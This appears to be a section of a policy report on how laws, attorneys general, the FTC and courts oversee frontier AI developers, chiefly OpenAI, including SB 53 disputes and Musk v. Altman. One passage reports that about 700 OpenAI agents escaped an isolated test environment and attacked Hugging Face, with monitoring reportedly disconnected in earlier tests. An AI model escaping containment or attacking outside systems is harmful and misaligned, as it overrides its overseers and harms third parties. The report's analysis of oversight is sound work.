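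OpenAI replied that the critics had misread the framework, which it said requires the extra safeguards only when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. The company admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said the safety report released with the model had clarified it. It added that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), agreed.

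The critics disputed both parts of the answer. Nathan Calvin of Encode found nothing ambiguous in the documents. Encode helped sponsor SB 53, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, so it has a stake in a strict reading. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. It also doubted that the company could show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks independently.

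If the framework requires the safeguards for every model at the High level, OpenAI broke its own rule, and its later explanation amounts to an amendment. If the text supports OpenAI's reading, the dispute is over how sure the company had to be that the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for this. It had chosen caution when it was unsure about the model's cyber capability, but it went ahead with the release despite its doubt about autonomy. It did have some test results to support its judgement about autonomy, though the people who vouched for them included the SAG, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints.

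Even if a court rejected OpenAI's reading, it might not find every alleged violation. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. That exception covers statements about compliance, but not the separate duty to follow the framework.

No finding, penalty or settlement had become public by late November 2026, more than nine months after the complaint. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so it may have investigated and found no violation, or it may never have investigated. The Midas Project could not take the case to court itself, because SB 53 reserves that right for the Attorney General. OpenAI kept selling the model throughout the early dispute, and the complaint gave no one the power to stop it.

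### Why a binding framework may become a narrow one

SB 53 lets a developer write its own rules and then penalises it for breaking them. Suppose a company has promised ten kinds of test before each release, although four would satisfy the law. The six extra tests may make the model safer, but the company could be penalised up to $1 million each time it breaks its promise to run one. Its lawyers can reduce that risk by moving the six tests into a second document that the law does not cover.

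OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, less than four months after the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint. It designates this document, not the older Preparedness Framework, as its framework under SB 53. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls the new framework a "watered-down version" of the old one. The new framework omits the Preparedness Framework's call to halt development when a model reaches the Critical level. It says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside advice, while the Preparedness Framework commits the company to working with outside evaluators. The Preparedness Framework also covers models that employees use internally. The new framework mostly covers models released to the public and applies to internal use only where a model might get around human oversight.

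The newer framework covers a broader range of subjects, including harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are not among the Preparedness Framework's main categories. The critics' comparison is therefore strongest on procedures, such as who must test a model and when work must stop.

When it published the new framework, OpenAI (2026) explained that the Preparedness Framework remains its foundation for managing the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law, while the new framework applies the relevant parts to specific legal duties. OpenAI also wants the Preparedness Framework to advance the science of managing severe risks, so it may define those risks differently and does not depend on the law's computing thresholds.

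There is a good argument for this separation. Researchers can try a demanding new rule more freely if a failed experiment does not break the law, and a company that had to put everything in one enforceable document might drop its most ambitious commitments. But the separation leaves OpenAI's more demanding promises outside the document that SB 53 most clearly enforces.

The timing fits the idea that legal risk encouraged a narrower text, but does not prove it. California and the EU already required such a document, and OpenAI might have written the same framework without the complaint. Earlier drafts would be better evidence, as would a comparison of several developers' frameworks before and after the law took effect.

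A company that moves a safety promise out of its SB 53 framework avoids that law's penalty for breaking the promise, but general consumer law still applies. If the company advertises a safety practice that it does not follow, a state can sue it for deceiving the public, whichever document describes the practice.

Critics soon accused OpenAI of breaking the narrower framework too. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a second analysis by the Midas Project, which alleged at least three violations in 2026. This new framework sorts models into risk tiers from one to three, but OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or Astra. Its published assessments under the Preparedness Framework did not cover loss of control, the danger that its own incidents had made most prominent.

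OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. Its framework gives it some room to argue this, because it commits the company to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and sets out none for harmful manipulation. The defence is weaker for loss of control, for which the framework describes three tiers and states that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of harm. Because of the qualification, an enforcer would first have to show that publishing a tier was practicable.

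A law could reduce the incentive by setting minimum content for every framework, so that a developer could not lower its legal risk by promising less. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits. Kimura, a critic, told Fortune (2026) that such duties could become a "moat" around established companies, because small developers would struggle to pay for the staff, technology and review committees. OpenAI had made a similar argument a year earlier, when it wanted fewer state requirements. The objection is weaker against a law like SB 53, which applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

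### Supervising OpenAI as a charity

California and Delaware have an additional power over OpenAI that they lack over most of its competitors, because OpenAI has a nonprofit parent. A nonprofit has no owners who could sue if its directors neglected its purpose, so the law gives that job to the state attorney general. California's attorney general also has this role for nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, so both attorneys general supervise it. Anthropic has no nonprofit parent for them to supervise.

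The two officials had the most leverage when OpenAI needed them not to oppose its restructuring. MLex (2025) reported that in September 2025, after the deaths of several young ChatGPT users, the officials told OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required safe deployment and that their offices would enforce this. The agreements followed in October. The investigation and negotiations had taken a year and a half, according to *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) from the California Attorney General's Office. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions across the California and Delaware agreements, including the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions.

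These concessions are strong evidence of effective power, because OpenAI first proposed a different plan and then accepted changes that limited its directors. But that power depended on OpenAI needing something from the state. Once the restructuring was complete, the attorneys general had to rely on continuing rights, set out in paragraphs 18 to 20 of the memorandum with the California Attorney General.

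Under paragraph 18, senior managers of the for-profit company must be available to meet the Attorney General's office every quarter, and more often if needed. Members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations before these meetings. The paragraph does not mention the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), so the state has no scheduled meeting with the body that can halt a release, though it could ask for one. A model could also go from its last test to its launch between two quarterly meetings.

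Paragraph 19 requires 21 days' notice of a change of mission, a change of control, a loss of the nonprofit's right to appoint directors, or a move out of California, but not of a model release. The notice period begins only when the state has all the material facts, so OpenAI cannot use up the 21 days with an incomplete filing.

Paragraph 20 addresses the shortage of staff by letting the Attorney General hire outside experts, whose reasonable costs the nonprofit must pay. This power is unusual, and it is valuable because a state lawyer may not be able to judge an AI company's technical claims. But the experts' task is to review the transactions that require notice under paragraph 19. The paragraph does not clearly let the state charge the nonprofit for experts who examine a dangerous model, and a court might have to decide whether it can.

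### From the Hugging Face attack to a lawsuit

California used different powers after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days. They had escaped from a test environment meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

A group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, warning that the company might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy law and demanding an immediate response (State attorneys general, 2026). They relied partly on press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. A letter cannot compel an answer, but it puts the company on notice and lets states pool their staff.

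California announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a binding demand for information, on 30 September. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company and its models. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

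Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, 47 days after the subpoena and just under four months after the company's disclosure. That was fast compared with the restructuring review. Neither of the suit's two claims depends on an AI-specific law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and of creating a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a community shares.

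Bonta may have chosen general laws because of a limit in SB 53. Most incidents that developers must report under that act involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the Hugging Face attack injured nobody. The act also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that greatly increases catastrophic risk, but the state would have to prove the increase. Under the general laws, which are older, Bonta can argue that the testing was unsafe and that OpenAI's statements about it were false, without showing that a catastrophe was close.

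On the testing, he argues that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. Not For Private Gain describes some of the warning signs. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI resumed cyber tests three days later. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports the company's reply to the suit, which was that it was being singled out for a problem every major developer had found. Even if the problem is common, that does not show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate.

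The investigation obtained facts that the public did not have, though perhaps not everything the state wanted to know. According to the complaint, the figure of about 80 incidents came from OpenAI's statements to investigators, while the company had publicly disclosed only 27. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that Bonta's office also claimed OpenAI had not answered its "detailed questions", so the full extent of the problem remained unknown.

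The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up related profits. It also asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI's for-profit company and its nonprofit. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far higher if it counted every misled customer separately. For future safety, the court order matters more than the penalties because it could govern how OpenAI tests its next models, but Bonta needs a judge to grant it.

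### The federal government's voluntary approach

No federal statute requires a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, examines some models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers. It therefore has almost no formal power over a launch. Its effective power may be somewhat greater, because a bad result could influence a chief executive who feared public criticism.

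The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. President Donald Trump and six technology executives, including Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed it on 29 September 2026. CBS News describes it as a "joint commitment" to strong internal controls, and the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that it also covers an outside auditor and a board committee. A company would break no law merely by ignoring these promises, but a regulator might pursue it for publicly and falsely claiming to keep them.

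The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, has binding powers. On 14 October 2026 it served civil investigative demands on OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to the critics' page *OpenAI Report Card*. These demands work much like subpoenas, and the FTC can ask a court to enforce them. If it finds unfair or deceptive conduct, it can seek an order forbidding it. Under its main consumer-protection law, the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation, but it can seek penalties if the company later breaks the order. The demands came twelve weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and they gave the FTC no say over the next release.

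The federal government has tried to weaken state regulation. Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with laws the administration considered "onerous". Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) explains that the order did not itself cancel any state law. A White House framework from March 2026 went further, proposing that Congress stop states from regulating AI development. The National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026) notes that states could still enforce general fraud and consumer protection laws. Under this proposal, a state might therefore lose a law like SB 53 but keep the kind of law that Bonta used in November.

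In July the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws if they conflicted with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, objected that the agency has no authority to override state law. No federal statute had overridden state AI laws by 29 November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

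Pressure may have changed state law even without a federal statute. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker law based on notice, before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. The lawsuits may not have caused the change, since businesses had objected to the old law for other reasons. But a state that expects years of litigation may give up a power that the courts would have let it keep.

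In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed to override state AI laws for three years (Kelley 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the areas covered by SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. On 19 November, Trahan called for a version that would set a federal minimum and let stricter state laws stand. The choice matters a great deal for Illinois, whose audits would not yet have begun if Congress acted in 2027.

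### Powers, use and time taken

The California Attorney General appears three times in the table because his powers under SB 53, charity law and general law differ in strength and in what he has done with them.

| Regulator and legal basis | Strongest relevant power | Use by late 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, AI Act | Restrict or withdraw a model; fine up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | First binding requests for information | Within five months of gaining enforcement powers |
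| California Attorney General, SB 53 | Seek up to $1 million per violation after the event | No public outcome on the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint | More than nine months since the complaint |
| California Attorney General, charity law | Oppose a restructuring; enforce the memorandum in court | Won commitments from OpenAI in October 2025 | A year and a half |
| Delaware Attorney General, charity law | Oppose a restructuring | Won parallel commitments in October 2025 | At least seven weeks from the joint letter to the agreement |
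| California Attorney General, general law | Compel information; ask a court for orders and penalties | Subpoena on 30 September; lawsuit on 16 November | Just under four months from OpenAI's disclosure to the lawsuit |
| New York, RAISE Act | Seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | None; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Too early to measure |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Require audits | None; audits begin in 2028 | Too early to measure |
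| Federal Trade Commission, consumer law | Compel documents; seek an order against unfair or deceptive conduct | Demands to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October | Twelve weeks from OpenAI's disclosure to the demands |
| White House, voluntary accord | None that a court could enforce | Six executives signed on 29 September | Ten weeks from OpenAI's disclosure to the signing |

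## Comparing courts' powers with what they have decided

California's Attorney General can sue OpenAI, but only a judge can order the company to change how it tests its models. Executives have more reason to obey a court than to obey any other overseer, because a judge can fine or jail someone who defies an order. But a court cannot open a case itself. Someone with the right to sue must file before the deadline for that kind of claim and prove a legal wrong.

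### What a court can do and who can ask

| Power | Who may bring the case | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid an act or undo it | Someone the act injures; a state attorney general acting for the public | A legal wrong and, usually, harm that money would not repair |
| Award damages | Whoever suffered the loss | A breach of duty or a defective product that caused the loss |
| Enforce a charity's commitments | A state attorney general; the charity's directors; sometimes a donor | A binding commitment and a breach of it |
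| Hold directors to their duty to monitor | The company, or a shareholder suing on its behalf | Bad faith by the directors, and harm to the company |
| Compel documents and testimony | Either side in a lawsuit; in Delaware, also a shareholder who asks to inspect records | Relevance to the case; for a shareholder, a proper purpose |

To sue in a US federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which requires a concrete injury, past or imminent, that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Someone who fears that a future model will help terrorists build a weapon would probably not have standing, because the harm is uncertain and everyone faces it. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, had an obvious injury when they sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. A state attorney general can sue without a personal injury, and so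 has a better chance of acting before anyone is hurt.

Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, requires directors to monitor their company's central risks. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings such risks to the board, or if they knowingly ignore the system's warnings, but not if they make an honest misjudgement.

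In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for food safety. In 2021, a lower Delaware court allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors after two crashes of the 737 Max, and the directors settled for $237.5 million.

OpenAI's directors could point to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) as their monitoring system. A shareholder would then have to show that serious warnings reached the board and that the directors knowingly ignored them. Warnings that managers kept to themselves would not prove that. The shareholder would also have to show that the company suffered a loss, so a reckless launch that made money and harmed only outsiders would be a poor basis for a claim. Any damages would go to the company. No reported decision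 has applied directors' duty of oversight to the release of a frontier model.

Shareholders of a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) can also sue the directors for failing to weigh its public purpose. They must own at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion in spring 2026, 2 percent was worth about $17 billion. At Anthropic, the threshold fell to $2 million when the company listed in November. Its directors would still have a good defence if they had weighed the public purpose and chosen revenue.

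### Musk v. Altman

The largest court test of nonprofit control came from Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He sued in California state court in February 2024, dropped that case, and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August 2024.

Two claims against OpenAI, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, went to trial. Musk alleged that he had given money for a charitable purpose and that they had breached a charitable trust by using it to build a business. He also alleged unjust enrichment, meaning that they had kept gains they had no right to. A further claim accused Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, of helping them breach the trust.

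Musk wanted $150 billion paid to the charity and OpenAI's for-profit structure unwound, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). He also asked the court to remove Altman from the board and both Altman and Brockman from their executive posts. If the court had granted all this, it would have gone further than any safety board by dismissing the chief executive and reversing the restructuring.

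OpenAI replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. It argued that Musk knew this and had sued because he couldn't control the company, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. Musk also had a commercial motive, because he had founded a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In February 2025 he and other investors offered $97.5 billion for the charity's assets while the judge was still considering his request to block the restructuring, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Injunction malfunction* (2025). Musk asked for the damages to go to the charity, which partly answered the objection that he stood to benefit, but xAI would still have gained from the upheaval at OpenAI.

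#### The request for an emergency order

In late 2024, Musk asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have stopped OpenAI's conversion until the trial. *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the test. A plaintiff must show that he is likely to win and to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours him, and that the order would serve the public interest. A plaintiff who raises only "serious questions" about the merits can still succeed, but the balance of hardship must then be sharply in his favour.

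Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the request on 4 March 2025, about three months after Musk made it. She called it a "toss-up" whether his donations had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In a separate antitrust request, xAI relied on three news articles as evidence that OpenAI had pressed investors not to fund its competitors. She gave the articles little weight because they were hearsay, and noted that xAI had produced no statement from any investor. A plaintiff who learns of a dangerous launch from the press would have the same difficulty.

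The judge took the conversion seriously enough to offer a trial on that claim in autumn 2025, citing the public interest and the "potential for harm if a conversion contrary to law occurred", according to Courthouse News. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction* quotes a commentator named Lovely, who took her order as a sign that the core claim might have merit even though Musk's standing was uncertain. But OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, and the trial did not begin until April 2026. By then, a court would have had to undo a finished transaction, which is harder than postponing one.

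#### The trial and the verdict

Before the trial, the judge split the case so that the court would decide liability first and remedies later, and limited the jury to an advisory role, as Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026) reports. In the District Court's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), she also kept the jurors from hearing about OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General and Delaware's letter of non-objection. OpenAI's witnesses could mention that they had negotiated with the two states, but not the outcome. Nobody from either attorney general's office was going to testify, so Musk's lawyers could not have questioned either office about the outcome.

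The same order limited the testimony of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and Musk's expert on AI safety. It allowed him to tell the jury that AI carries substantial risks and that companies have strong incentives to pursue it anyway. It excluded his opinion that unaddressed risks could become catastrophic, because that opinion relied on other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction, which he had not adopted as his own. The ruling concerned one expert's evidence in a dispute about donations. A plaintiff who wanted to stop a model because of catastrophic risk would need evidence about that model, such as test results, that an expert could defend under questioning.

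After a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reports that the law allowed three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk filed his complaint in August 2024, so the cut-off dates were August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second. He added Microsoft in November 2024, which made its cut-off date November 2021. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reports the same dates, and that the jurors found any harm to Musk had come before them. Musk had argued that he understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023.

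The judge accepted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Her written order followed on 20 May.

Musk said he would appeal, but a party normally cannot appeal until the whole case is over, and his claims about competition and false advertising were still waiting for a second phase. On 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims she had dismissed. By 10 August she had not done so and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's review of the court file, *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (roughly, "AI's lawsuit of the century, to be continued"). xAI's appeal that summer concerned trade secrets, though some headlines confused it with this case.

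An appeal would be difficult because appeal courts usually defer to a trial judge on questions of fact, and when Musk should have discovered the change is largely a question of fact. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. In Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, so the review would concentrate on the judge's own findings.

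### What the verdict leaves open

The verdict defeated Musk's attempt to undo OpenAI's restructuring, unless he wins on appeal, but it did not decide whether the restructuring was lawful. The verdict form required jurors to stop once they found that a claim had been filed too late, so they never considered whether a charitable trust existed or whether Altman and Brockman had breached it.

Supporters of both sides have claimed more than this. After the verdict, Musk wrote that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity", but the jury made no finding that they had stolen anything. Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, told The Free Press Journal that the question of whether OpenAI broke its charitable mission was "mostly alleviated". That is a fair comment on the risk to investors, who no longer had to fear a $150 billion award, but the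 legal question is still unanswered.

The case is also weak evidence about the SSC. The jury's decision depended on events before the cut-off dates in 2021 and 2022, but the committee got its powers in September 2024 and gained more in October 2025. Those earlier events cannot show whether today's nonprofit can stop a launch.

Deadlines for lawsuits let companies and their investors know when a decision is safe from challenge, and they get cases to court before witnesses forget. But control of a company can weaken through many small steps, and a donor may not have enough proof to sue until the deadline has passed. California's attorney general has more time, ten years for a breach of charitable trust. But in April 2025 Attorney General Rob Bonta declined to join Musk's suit against OpenAI, and six months later he agreed not to object to the company's restructuring.

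### Enforcing the restructuring agreements

California Attorney General Bonta can seek to enforce the conditions of his agreement with OpenAI in court. Paragraph 24 of the memorandum lets either the state or OpenAI's nonprofit take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Because OpenAI signed the commitments, the state would not have to prove that a charitable trust existed, which is the point on which Musk's request for an injunction failed.

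As of late November 2026, there was no public sign that either party had used paragraph 24. California's lawsuit of 16 November relies on general law instead, perhaps because the Hugging Face attack happened during testing, but the memorandum is clearest about the SSC's power over releases.

Some promises in the memorandum would be harder to enforce than others. If the SSC ordered a halt and the company launched the model anyway, the state would need to prove little more than the order and the launch. It would be harder to show that the PBC's directors had broken their duty to consider only the mission on safety issues. If the SSC ordered no halt and the directors approved a launch after a long discussion of a competitor's new product, the state would have to prove what they took into account, probably from minutes, emails and testimony.

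One of Delaware's conditions is much easier to check. The Delaware Department of Justice says that within a year of the restructuring, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the SSC's chair, must not sit on the PBC's board. That deadline fell in late October 2026, and a judge could check compliance by comparing the two boards' membership lists.

Other plaintiffs get little help from these agreements. Under paragraph 23, the California memorandum has "no impact on any other case", and Gonzalez Rogers cited that clause when she kept the document from Musk's jury. An employee or a member of the public who believes OpenAI has broken a condition would have to persuade the state to act.

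### Orders that changed AI systems

Courts have been more willing to intervene over personal data and copyright than over safety. In August 2024, Ireland's data-protection regulator asked the country's High Court to restrict the social network X's use of Europeans' posts to train the chatbot Grok. Within days, X promised the court to suspend its use of posts collected between May and August, and it later made the promise permanent. The threat of an order was enough to get the regulator what it wanted without a final ruling.

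A German court ruled just as quickly in a developer's favour. In May 2025, four days before Meta was due to start training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a consumer group's urgent request to block the training. An ordinary copyright case took longer, about a year. GEMA, a German music-rights society, sued OpenAI, and in November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs and ordered the company to stop storing and reproducing them. OpenAI could still appeal.

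In a copyright suit by *The New York Times*, a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve chat records that it would otherwise have deleted. The order changed how the company ran its service, but not the model itself. Italy's data-protection regulator, which is not a court, went further in March 2023, when its order led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks.

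None of these cases concerned catastrophic risk, and no court in any country is publicly known to have stopped or delayed a model because of it. Data-protection and copyright claimants can point to a specific law and to posts or lyrics that a company has already used, but someone who fears a catastrophe usually has to argue from test results that only the developer holds.

### When an emergency order could arrive in time

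Musk's federal case took 21 months from complaint to verdict, and the judge had expected that the whole case might not be ready for trial until 2027 or 2028. A release takes weeks, as when OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, the month after it first warned that the model might be at the Critical level. An ordinary lawsuit filed when OpenAI gave that warning would have gone to trial long after the model had spread to customers.

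A temporary restraining order is much faster. A federal judge can issue one within days or even hours, and can do so without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. An order issued that way lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it, which leaves time for a hearing on a longer injunction. California's courts have a similar procedure.

To get such an order against a launch, a plaintiff would have to know about the launch beforehand, have standing, and bring evidence a judge would trust. A private plaintiff would usually also have to put up money to cover the developer's losses if the order turned out to be wrong. Few outsiders could meet all these conditions. A worried member of the public would probably lack both the information and standing, while an employee might know the date and test results but have no right to sue.

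The Attorney General would have the best chance, especially if the SSC had already ordered a halt and OpenAI's management was about to ignore it. The judge would then have to decide only whether the committee had the power to order the halt and had done so, not how dangerous the model was. Irreparable harm would also be easier to show, because a company cannot reliably take back a dangerous capability once outsiders have used it. But the state would need to learn of the conflict in time, and the memorandum does not require OpenAI to report a disputed release.

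If the committee had approved the launch or said nothing, the Attorney General would be asking a judge to overrule the company's technical staff within a few days, and most judges would hesitate to do that. A court can therefore do more to back an internal overseer's objection than to make up for the lack of one. The prospect of a court order backing the committee may also give an executive a reason to accept its decision without a lawsuit.

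### What witnesses must disclose

Lawsuits also bring out information that companies keep private. Each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, and a witness who lies risks prosecution for perjury. At the Oakland trial, Brockman revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to AP. This helps outsiders judge how OpenAI's leaders weigh a delay against a launch, because it shows how much one of them could gain or lose. Musk, on the other side, was asked whether xAI had used OpenAI's models to train Grok and answered "Partly".

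The trial also put testimony about OpenAI's internal oversight on the record. Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, testified about delays to releases, and former insiders including Mira Murati, Helen Toner and Rosie Campbell described how the company had handled safety and informed its board. Such testimony is better evidence of effective power than a charter is, though witnesses have their own points of view and answer only what the lawyers ask.

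The claims in a case also limit what a trial reveals. Gonzalez Rogers told Musk's lawyer that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial. She also excluded the findings of the law firm WilmerHale, which had investigated Altman's 2023 dismissal, because she did not want a "mini-trial" about the investigation. Jurors could hear that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but not that it had relied on an independent inquiry by a prominent firm.

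A settlement can end the disclosures. On 1 July 2026, Gonzalez Rogers appointed a mediator, R. David Proctor, to help the parties resolve all their remaining disputes. According to Mondaq's review, the talks are confidential, and Proctor has to tell her only whether they took place and whether they settled the case.

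## How democracy indices measure the distance between law and practice

A constitution can give parliament the power to question ministers and courts the power to overrule them, while in practice legislators and judges do what the president wants. Political scientists have measured this gap in governments for decades. It closely resembles the gap between a safety board's formal and effective power. Their main tools are indices, which combine the answers to fixed questions into a score. Some indices score legal texts, and others score how officials behave.

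### Scoring legal texts

The best-known source on legal texts is the Comparative Constitutions Project, led by the political scientist Zachary Elkins and the law professor Tom Ginsburg. Its researchers read national constitutions going back to 1789 and answer the same list of questions about each one. Its index of judicial independence gives a constitution one point for each of six protections:

- an explicit statement that the courts are independent
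- appointment for life
- a selection procedure that no single politician controls
- a removal procedure that no single politician controls
- a short list of permitted grounds for removal
- a ban on cutting judges' pay

A constitution with all six scores 6, even if the president telephones the judges before every important ruling.

The economists Lars Feld and Stefan Voigt built a broader legal index in *Economic Growth and Judicial Independence* (2003). It covers twelve features of the law on each country's highest court, including how hard it is to change the court's legal basis, who assigns cases to judges and whether the court can strike down legislation.

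Anyone can check a score of this kind by reading the clause behind it. But a constitution is only one of the texts that give officials their powers. The United Kingdom has no single written constitution, and elsewhere an ordinary statute may expand or reduce a court's powers. Someone who scored only OpenAI's published documents would likewise miss the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) its approval right, which was not public after the restructuring.

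### Scoring practice from events or expert answers

Feld and Voigt also built an index of practice, based on events a researcher can look up. It covers eight matters, such as whether judges left before their terms ended, whether politicians changed the number of judges, whether judges' pay kept up with prices, and whether the rest of the government carried out the court's decisions. They score each matter between 0 and 1 and average the scores.

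Researchers can count removals without guessing a judge's motives, but they cannot measure many other powers by counting how often they are used. A parliament that never investigates the president may be too weak to start an investigation or may have found nothing to investigate, and the count is zero in both cases. Other researchers therefore ask experts how much an institution could do.

The largest project of this kind is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Its 2026 edition updated the scores for 182 countries. V-Dem takes some facts from legal texts, such as the length of a head of government's term, for which it uses Elkins and Ginsburg's data. Experts answer the questions that need judgement.

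The Parliamentary Powers Index combines law and practice in a single score. The political scientists Steven Fish and Matthew Kroenig published it in *The Handbook of National Legislatures* (2009). The score is the share of 32 statements that are true of a legislature, so one with 20 of the 32 powers scores 0.63. Some statements concern legal rights, such as whether the legislature can remove the head of government, and others concern practice, such as whether it regularly questions officials. Fish and Kroenig relied on expert answers and constitutions.

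A single score that combines law and practice cannot show the gap between them. A legislature with strong rights that it never uses could score the same as one with few rights that it uses fully. The 32 statements also count equally, although the right to dismiss a government matters more than most of the others. Svitlana Chernykh, David Doyle and Timothy Power addressed this in 2017 by asking experts how much each power should count.

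### What V-Dem asks its experts

Fish and Kroenig later managed several of V-Dem's questions about legislatures, which separate law from practice much more clearly. In *V-Dem Codebook v15*, Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2025) instruct experts to watch for the phrases "by law" and "in practice". V-Dem sometimes takes the legal and practical parts of a question from different sources, so that one person's view of the law does not influence the answer about practice.

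One question reads, "In practice, does the legislature routinely question executive branch officials?" The expert answers yes or no, where no means never or very rarely. Questioning includes summoning the head of government to explain a policy or to testify. Because the question is about regular practice, a legislature that has the right to summon ministers but never does so scores zero.

The question on investigations asks how likely a legislative body would be to investigate and reach a conclusion "unfavorable to the executive" if the executive did something unconstitutional, illegal or unethical. The five answers run from "extremely unlikely" to "certain or nearly certain". In a year with no wrongdoing to investigate, this hypothetical wording works better than a count of investigations because a legislature can still get a high score.

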